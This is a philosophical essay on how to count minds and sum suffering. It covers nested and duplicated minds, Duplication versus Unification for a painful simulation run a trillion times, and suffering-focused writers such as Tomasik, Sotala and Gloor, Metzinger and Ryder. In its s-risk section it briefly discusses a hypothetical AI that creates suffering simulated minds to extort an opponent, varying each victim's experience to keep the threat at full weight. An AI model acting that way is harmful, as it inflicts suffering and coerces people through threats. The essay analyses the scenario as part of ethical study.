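Minds can also contain other minds. In the China brain thought experiment, the people of China telephone one another in a pattern that reproduces the workings of a brain. Functionalists should accept that this creates a collective mind. The citizens remain conscious while they take part, so Tomasik counts at least two layers of consciousness, one inside the other (*Fuzzy, Nested Minds Problematize Utilitarian Aggregation*, 2015).

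Adding the collective mind to the total is hard because there may be more than one. If we leave out a citizen whose calls make little difference, "China minus one person" seems to be a collective mind too, and we could leave out a different person each time. With a population of about 1.4 billion, that could give more than a billion overlapping minds. If the China brain is in pain, they would all be in nearly the same pain, even though no one had built a copy.

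Tomasik thinks questions about the exact number of minds are silly, but hard to avoid for someone who wants to add up welfare. His view makes them harder to answer, since he regards every subsystem of the universe as conscious to some degree. He considers several rules for deciding which systems to count.

The usual approach is to pick out the most noticeable levels of organisation, such as citizens and the nation, and then the most unified individuals at each level. We weight each individual by how sentient it seems and add the results. This gives a sensible answer for the China brain, but it depends on which levels and boundaries we notice. If organs count, it is unclear whether the two lungs count separately or as a pair, and whether each chamber of the heart counts in addition to the heart.

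We could avoid nesting by counting only the smallest minds or only the largest. But counting only the citizens leaves out the collective mind, whose experience differs from theirs, while counting only the collective mind ignores 1.4 billion people who are still conscious. The smallest level might also be atoms, and the largest the whole multiverse.

A rule that counts every subset of the universe needs no judgment about levels or boundaries. But a set of *N* things has 2^*N* subsets, so the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe would give about 2^(10⁸⁰) systems. Most would be scattered collections containing about half of all atoms. One would consist of half your brain and half the brain of someone on the other side of the planet. Requiring each system to be connected in space and time removes the scattered ones, but still leaves your body, your body plus a cubic centimetre of air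 in front of your forehead, and countless other variations. Tomasik thinks these variations should count as roughly one individual.

A more promising rule uses templates. For each kind of experience, such as a particular kind of fear, we describe the process it involves and count only the smallest systems that carry it out. This excludes your body plus some air, because your body alone already fits the template. But a broad view of sentience might need as many templates as there are subsets of the universe, and a short list could leave out much of the suffering that matters.

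Tomasik also considers valuing the universe as a whole, without dividing it into individuals. Particles and kinetic energy would be easy to add up, but they have little to do with welfare, which seems to require someone whose feelings we can assess. For now he keeps the usual approach of dividing the universe into individuals, hoping that it approximates what he would accept after more thought, and leaves the problem to future generations. Under this approach, two separate brains in pain count as two individuals and the suffering doubles, but only because we already see the brains as separate.

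Even the separation between minds can come in degrees. *Mind is uncountable*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a surgeon who divides a conscious patient's brain one nerve fibre at a time. If one experience becomes two, and no single cut causes the change, there must be a stage in between at which the number of experiences is not a whole number.

### Pruss's third mind

In *Functionalism and the Number of Minds*, Pruss (2004) uses the problem of boundaries to argue against functionalism. He describes a mind as a set of boxes that exchange signals. Functionalists hold that only the pattern matters, meaning how each box responds to its inputs and how the boxes are connected, so any system with the same pattern as a mind is also a mind.

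Suppose someone makes a distant copy, A\*, of a conscious mind, A. Most people would count two minds, but functionalism implies a third. We can pair each box in A with its twin in A\* and treat each pair as a single box. When both members are in the same state, the pair is in that state. If they ever differ, the pair is broken and the whole system counts as dead. Since A and A\* never diverge, the paired system, A\*\*, has the same pattern and history as A, so a functionalist must count it as a mind too. If A is in pain, copying it has tripled the suffering. The same method would turn ten copies into 1,023 minds, one for each group of one or more copies.

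One reply is that a system containing a smaller mind is not itself a mind. Pruss responds by imagining that a tiny conscious person replaces one simple part of your brain and reliably does its job. You would presumably stay conscious. If we say instead that the smaller minds no longer count as minds, A and A\* are both excluded because A\*\* contains them, which leaves one mind rather than two.

A functionalist could also object that A\*\* is just two unconnected machines, so Pruss ties their inputs and outputs together so that both always receive and send the same signals. He doubts that this would create a third person. He also starts with a single electronic mind, duplicates every chip and wire, and cuts the joints between the duplicates one by one. As with Bostrom's insulator, no particular cut seems to change the number of minds.

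Unification would give one mind, but Pruss rejects that as well. A and A\* might diverge tomorrow, and the number of minds today should not depend on what happens later. If they are the same mind today, and each remains the same mind over time, they would still be the same mind after thinking different thoughts. This is a good objection to the claim that there is one thinker, but it has less force against Bostrom's version of Unification, which concerns experiences and allows two people to share a single experience.

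The argument applies only to deterministic minds. If a box makes random choices, its twin will sometimes choose differently, so the pair won't behave like a single box. Pruss thinks the claim that every possible conscious mind needs randomness would be strong and controversial.

Tomasik's weights do not remove the third mind, because A\*\* has a simple mapping and its own weights add up to 1. The template rule does better because it excludes A\*\*, which contains a smaller system with the same experience, but counts both the tiny person and the surrounding brain, whose experiences differ. But the rule fails when a single computer has duplicate chips. If ten chips each have a duplicate on the same wires, any choice of one chip from each pair makes a complete computer. Taken literally, the rule gives 1,024 smallest systems, but only two once someone has separated the duplicates.

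### Johnson's popcorn

Tomasik sees the lack of a correct count as a reason to make a moral choice. Michael Johnson of the Qualia Research Institute, which looks for exact mathematical descriptions of experience, thinks that lack makes the project of reducing suffering incoherent. In *Why I think the Foundational Research Institute should rethink its approach* (2017), he criticised the Berlin-based group that Tomasik co-founded to study how best to reduce suffering.

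Johnson gives the example of a shaken bag of popcorn, which simulates someone being tortured under one contrived interpretation but not under others. If no interpretation is objectively correct, he argues, there is no answer to whether torture took place, and working out which computations matter most is "provably impossible". He adds that Tomasik and Eliezer Yudkowsky both see minds as computations, yet Tomasik believes many animals suffer and Yudkowsky is confident that they do not. Without a fact about suffering, neither can show that the other is wrong. Johnson also thinks it is dangerous to combine an urgent duty to eliminate suffering with the freedom to define it for oneself.

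Max Daniel, then the group's executive director, replied that tables are just as hard to define, yet nobody finds it contradictory to talk about them. Tomasik's own comparison with tables also applies to the wall. Any large block of matter contains the shape of a table if we imagine carving it out, but we call only the natural cases tables. Johnson answers that a word like "suffering" gets its meaning from familiar uses and may lose it when we apply it to simulated brains or video game characters. A commenter clarified the difference by noting that vagueness about tables would also be a problem if we had serious disputes about borderline tables.

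The popcorn example is easier to answer. Tomasik points out that finding thirst in a model of a dog's brain lets us predict that the dog will look for its water bowl, while finding the same thirst in a wall doesn't help us predict where its molecules will go next. In *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*, Manheim (2024) argues that a list of whole numbers could "run" a program in the same way if we match each number to a step. But someone has to run the program elsewhere to find out what the steps are, so the computing happens there. Commenters objected that this rules out some bad interpretations without giving a general test for good ones.

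Encryption shows why such a test is difficult. Johnson quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson on a brain simulation that runs entirely on encrypted data. To anyone without the key, it looks like meaningless shuffling, and the dog test fails. Most people would still be reluctant to say that the simulated person's pain depends on who has the key. Tomasik's simplicity measure may handle this case better, because *K* counts only the length of the translating program, not its running time, and a short program could try every possible key.

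Jessica Taylor accepts that interpretations may be relative to a "reference machine", a standard computer against which we measure simplicity, but denies that this is a fatal flaw. The universal prior, a formal way of favouring simple predictions, also depends on a reference machine. A strange enough choice of machine makes strange predictions look simple, but people can recognise those predictions as strange.

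These replies show that the lack of a unique interpretation does not make every interpretation acceptable, but they don't remove the disagreements. Someone who gave the three readings in the invented example weights of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10 would value the computer at −51 instead of −90.1. That person and someone who valued it at −90.1 would agree that a second computer doubles the badness and that switching one off helps, provided they also agree on where each computer ends. Agreement is harder when people differ over whether a signal is a reward or a punishment, since one might want to stop a program that the other wants to keep running.

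In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Brian Tomasik, October 6, 2016* (2016), Tomasik discussed such disagreements with Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grantmaking organisation. Tomasik held that everything, even an electron, fits the concept of consciousness to some degree. Muehlhauser replied that we don't use other concepts this way, and that someone who loves brutalist architecture in Ukraine, for example, has no reason to love sea slugs a little. Tomasik answered that tiny degrees of fit could matter to someone trying to maximise a total, if there were enough sea slugs. They agreed that perhaps no experiment could settle their dispute. Learning many more facts and watching which way their intuitions moved might give them a little evidence about what they would value on reflection.

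## One painful simulation run a trillion times

If someone can run a painful program as often as they like, a dispute over one extra copy becomes a dispute over an enormous total. Suppose a simulated mind suffers one unit of pain per run, and someone runs it a trillion times. Suppose also that everyone agrees that the program feels pain and that each run takes place on its own computer, so the only question is how to count the suffering.

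Under Duplication, the runs add up however alike they are. Under Unification, the total depends on how many different experiences they produce.

| The trillion runs | Total under Duplication | Total under Unification |
|---|---|---|
| All identical | 10¹² | 1 |
| *k* distinct versions | 10¹² | about *k* |
| All different | 10¹² | 10¹² |

The two views can also imply opposite choices, for example if we can either stop all but one of the identical runs or make the pain 1 per cent milder in every run. Under Duplication, stopping the runs removes almost the whole trillion units of suffering, while easing the pain removes only 10 billion. Under Unification, stopping them removes nothing, because the last run still produces the same experience, while easing the pain removes a hundredth of a unit.

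Under Unification, as Bostrom defines it, it doesn't matter whether the runs happen together or one after another. Once the program has run, every later run adds no pain. Counting only simultaneous runs as one experience would avoid this, but then running the program a trillion times in a row, instead of all at once, would produce a trillion units of pain instead of one.

### Small differences between runs

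If a counter on the wall of the simulated room showed each mind the number of its run, every run would include a slightly different visual experience. Strict Unification would then give a total of 10¹², although nobody's pain would have changed. The counter needs only 40 bits, since 2⁴⁰ is about 1.1 trillion.

A counter seems too trivial to matter so much. Tomasik writes on his website, Reducing Suffering, that most of us feel obliged to care similarly about things that differ only in trivial ways. He is talking about individual minds, but the same requirement seems reasonable for whole outcomes, where strict Unification violates it.

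A defender of Unification could answer by comparing only the painful part of each experience. Tomasik separates out the emotional part when he values individual minds. He thinks that having read the last Harry Potter book affects the value of your experiences only through the emotions it causes. Counting pains the same way would make the counter irrelevant and bring the total back to 1. But if two strangers had exactly the same kind of headache, their headaches would then count as one, however different the rest of their lives were.

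### Discounting similar minds

The other way to keep the total small is to discount minds that are nearly alike. One online essay does this for shrimp. Its author proposes that killing a simulated mind is wrong in proportion to how much it differs from the most similar mind running at the time. Applied to animals, this means that most shrimp add almost nothing. The author guesses that there are 10,000 meaningfully different shrimp minds at birth and a million different sets of surroundings they could encounter, which caps the number of distinct shrimp lives at 10 billion:

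10⁴ × 10⁶ = 10¹⁰

Farms kill about 500 billion shrimp a year, so on these figures each kind of life would occur about 50 times. If the 50 instances are scattered at random, reforming nine farms in ten has only about a 0.5 per cent chance (0.9⁵⁰) of reaching them all. If a kind of life's suffering counts in full until its last instance is gone, even a huge reform achieves very little. The essay's author accepts this result and recommends small improvements on every farm over large improvements on some. Making farms more uniform would also help, and in the ideal case trillions of shrimp in atomically identical surroundings would together count as one tortured shrimp.

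The main reply comes from a commenter, who says that if you were being tortured, creating a copy of you being tortured in the same way would seem horrible. The commenter adds, much as Bostrom does, that if duplicates added no suffering, your own torture would be harmless whenever an identical victim existed elsewhere. The essay's author answers that the victims still add up to one person, whose torture is very bad. This answer is consistent, but it gives the pain of each of 10 billion victims a ten-billionth of its usual weight, even though each feels all of it. The author also admits that torturing two identical human bodies intuitively seems worse than torturing one.

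The cap is also doubtful. Its author calls the estimates complete guesses, and the commenter points out that shrimp have eyes, whose view may change 30 or more times a second, so two shrimp that have been conscious for a day are very unlikely to have had exactly the same experiences. To get a cap of 10 billion, we have to treat a great many different lives as the same.

An invented rule shows how difficult it is to set such a discount. Let *s* be the similarity between any two minds, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical, and let *n* minds with one unit of pain each have a total of:

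*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*s*)

With *s* at 1 the total is 1, and with *s* at 0 it is *n*. If the counter lowers the similarity between runs to 0.99, the total for a trillion runs is about 1.01, which is sensible for anyone drawn to Unification. But when *s* is above 0, the total can never exceed 1/*s*, however large *n* is. If ordinary people are even 1 per cent alike in the relevant way, eight billion people in agony count as about 100. To avoid this, we would have to say that strangers have no relevant similarity, while runs with different counters are almost the same. On Tomasik's view, choosing that scale would be another moral decision.

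### How suffering-focused writers count

Several suffering-focused writers have warned about mass simulation. They treat more minds as more suffering, but their warnings don't include a reason to count exact copies separately. Bostrom's argument about torture is one such reason.

*Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (Tomasik, 2011) describes a future civilisation that runs "many copies of wild-animal life", most of which dies painfully soon after birth. The civilisation might also simulate decillions of learning agents self-aware enough to feel pain (a decillion is 10³³). Tomasik puts the chance that colonising space would cause more suffering than it prevents at about 70 per cent, partly because life on planets uses only a tiny fraction of the energy of stars. A civilisation that captured more of that energy could run vastly more computations, and he expects total suffering to rise unless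 suffering was extremely rare among them.

Tomasik probably uses "copies" loosely. He imagines a superintelligence simulating evolution on various kinds of planets, and scientists exploring organisms that might have existed. They would want each run to differ, because repeating a deterministic program with the same inputs gives the same answer. Simulations for research or prediction would therefore mostly differ, and their total suffering would be large even under strict Unification. Exact duplication is more likely when someone wants the same result many times, for example if millions of people play the opening scene of the same game.

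Exact duplication is also more likely in very simple minds. Tomasik coined the phrase "suffering subroutines" in 2011 for computations that an AI runs for some other purpose but that may matter morally. His examples in *A Dialogue on Suffering Subroutines* (2013), published by the group he co-founded, now called the Center on Long-Term Risk, include competing teams of software researchers inside a larger AI and the tiny processes that make up each researcher. Like his essay on nested minds, the dialogue leaves open how to count minds inside other minds. A self-contained, deterministic program whose complete state fits in 20 bits has only about a million possible starting states, so a trillion runs could produce at most about a million different histories. Strict Unification would therefore reduce the total by a factor of about a million or more, while a trillion complex minds could all differ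 and so count in full.

In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, Sotala and Gloor (2017) define a suffering risk, or s-risk, as one that would cause severe suffering on a scale vastly exceeding all suffering on Earth so far. They cite an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. In one simplified calculation, they give a mostly happy life a value of 1, a mostly unhappy life −1 and non-existence 0, and call an outcome net suffering if the unhappy lives outnumber the happy ones. They add lives together throughout and never discuss identical copies.

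Two of their scenarios could involve less suffering under Unification. In one, an AI simulates the history of life on Earth and so repeats the suffering of wild animals. An exact replay would add no suffering, because the animals have already had those experiences, but an AI without a complete record of the past could only produce variations, which would add some. In the other, an AI creates suffering minds to extort an opponent who cares about suffering. If the opponent believed in strict Unification, a threat to create a trillion identical victims would be no worse than a threat to create one. The AI could restore the full threat by making each victim's experience slightly different, for example by giving each one a counter.

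Other writers also infer the amount of suffering directly from the number of minds. Baumann (2017), in *S-risk FAQ*, warns that an AI might have reasons to run many simulations of sentient beings, for example to predict how humans would behave in a conflict, which could cause vast suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* counts creating 10²⁵ unhappy beings as an s-risk even in a future with 10³⁵ happy ones. That is one unhappy being for every 10 billion happy ones, so the severity comes from the absolute number of unhappy beings. If they were all exact duplicates, strict Unification would count them as a single unhappy life.

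The philosopher Thomas Metzinger comes closest to proposing a unit for the count. In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), he describes a "metric problem", which is how to divide suffering into countable episodes. The paper calls for a ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it, because such research might cause an "explosion of negative phenomenology". Metzinger gives priority to reducing suffering and refers readers to Magnus Vinding, another suffering-focused writer, for an introduction to that view.

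Metzinger suggests counting suffering in negative self-model moments. Each is the smallest unit of experience in which a conscious system represents something bad as happening to itself and cannot experience this as merely a representation. He proposes starting with how often these moments occur and including their intensity later. If each run of the painful program contained 1,000 of them, a trillion identical runs would contain 10¹⁵ occurrences but only 1,000 different moments. Metzinger's emphasis on frequency fits the larger figure better, but his unit divides up the experience of a single mind and leaves open whether the same moment in two machines counts once or twice.

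### Ryder's refusal to add

The psychologist Richard Ryder, who coined the word "speciesism", argued in *Painism Defended* (2015) that utilitarians are wrong to add pains across individuals. His theory, painism, is that causing or permitting pain to others is the only moral wrong, with pain defined to include every negative experience. He extends it to any robot or machine that can feel pain.

Ryder argues in *Speciesism and Painism* that pain should not be added up across individuals, because nobody experiences the total. He measures how wrong an event is by the pain of the person who suffers most. One individual in agony therefore matters more than a million who suffer slightly, and the number of sufferers in a disaster does not matter morally. He also objects that utilitarians could approve of a group of sadists torturing someone if the group's combined pleasure was great enough.

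If the trillion runs are a trillion individuals, the wrong amounts to one unit under painism. Unification gives the same figure, but Ryder can accept that there are a trillion separate pains. Putting counters on the walls doesn't change this total, and neither would replacing the copies with a trillion different victims. Painism therefore avoids the problem of small differences, but only because the number of victims doesn't affect its total, whether they are copies or strangers.

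Repeated runs are harder for painism because Ryder does allow adding within one individual. He measures pain as intensity multiplied by duration. Suppose a computer runs the same one-hour torture a trillion times in a row, erasing the mind's memory after each run. If the mind remains one individual throughout, its pain lasts about 114 million years, but if each reset creates a new individual, nobody suffers for more than an hour. Ryder's wording doesn't clearly support the larger figure even for one individual, since he refers to the duration of "recent pain" and to adding pains that happen at the same time. Either way, a painist has to know when one individual ends and another begins, while a utilitarian who accepts Duplication can add up the hours without settling that question.

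Ryder is right that nobody feels a trillion units, but an outcome could still be worse because more people are in agony. Sotala and Gloor mention a weaker view, on which no number of minor pains can be worse than torture. Someone could accept that and still think a million tortures are worse than one. Ryder also cares about the other victims, and says painist doctors should relieve whoever is suffering most and then move on to the next. Faced with a trillion identical torments, they would have a reason to stop each one in turn, although by his measure the event would remain just as bad until they stopped the last.

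### Pearce and unified experience

David Pearce, a philosopher who wants to use technology to abolish suffering, questions whether the simulated mind suffers, because he denies that digital computers can bind separate pieces of information into a unified experience. If he is right, a trillion runs contain no suffering under either Duplication or Unification, though a trillion copies of a living brain might still suffer.

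Tomasik has less reason to see a barrier here, since he regards unifying information as one of the things a brain's processing does. People who find Pearce persuasive may still worry about the number of runs. Someone 99.9 per cent sure that Pearce is right would expect a billion units of suffering from the trillion runs under Duplication, but only a thousandth of a unit under Unification if the runs are identical.

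### From simulations to atoms

Even a trillion is tiny compared with the numbers in Tomasik's essay on fundamental physics, on the Reducing Suffering website. He compares about 10¹⁰ humans with 10¹⁹ insects, 10³⁰ bacteria and 10⁸⁰ hydrogen atoms in the observable universe. If each atom had 10⁻⁷⁰ of a person's sentience, the atoms would have as much in total as all humans:

10⁸⁰ × 10⁻⁷⁰ = 10¹⁰

If they had any more sentience per atom, they would outweigh us. Tomasik takes the possibility seriously because he thinks suffering, like consciousness, is present everywhere to some degree. A hand withdraws from a hot stove, and two protons repel each other because both are positively charged. The reflex is vastly more complicated, but at the most abstract level both are responses that move something away.

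This argument multiplies by 10⁸⁰, which makes sense only if each atom counts separately, even when it duplicates another. Hydrogen atoms in the same state are exactly alike, so if they had experiences, each kind of experience would count only once under strict Unification, unless differences in the atoms' surroundings counted as differences in experience. Tomasik doesn't discuss Unification in this context, but the multiplication fits his leaning toward counting copies one by one.

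The comparison becomes even more lopsided when the far future is included. Tomasik makes the generous assumption that intelligent computation lasts 10²⁰⁰ years. Empty space would still contain vacuum energy after that, and by one estimate a random fluctuation would take 10^(10^(10⁵⁶)) years to start a new big bang. If the activity of empty space has any realistic weight above zero, it outweighs everything that minds ever do. Tomasik adds that even someone who thinks consciousness is all or nothing should allow some tiny probability that such activity is conscious. He also notes a 2014 proposal by the physicist Sean Carroll and colleagues that such fluctuations may not occur, which would weaken this part of the argument.

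Tomasik doesn't let the largest number decide everything. He calls adding up separate parts of the universe "misguided", though he still does it for want of a better method. In practice, he divides his effort among several moral concerns. The essay suggests this split as plausible:

| Concern | Share of resources |
|---|---|
| Clear suffering in higher animals, especially in nature | 10% |
| Insects and other creatures whose sentience is less certain | 25% |
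| Digital minds in the far future | 40% |
| The most speculative possibilities, such as suffering in physics | 25% |

He compares this to a moral parliament, an idea from Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord in which different ethical views negotiate like political parties. When a policy would help one concern and harm another, he imagines each side conceding what matters less to it to get what matters most. He thereby avoids concluding that all his efforts should go to "the suffering neutrinos and gluons", while still giving some weight to the possibility that they matter.

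Under a fixed split, raising the estimate of an atom's sentience a billionfold would take no money from animals. Tomasik does not derive the percentages from a formula, and someone who cared more about animals could reasonably choose different ones. The split also does not solve the counting problem within each share. Anyone spending the 40 per cent on digital minds would still have to decide whether preventing a trillion identical runs does more good than preventing one.
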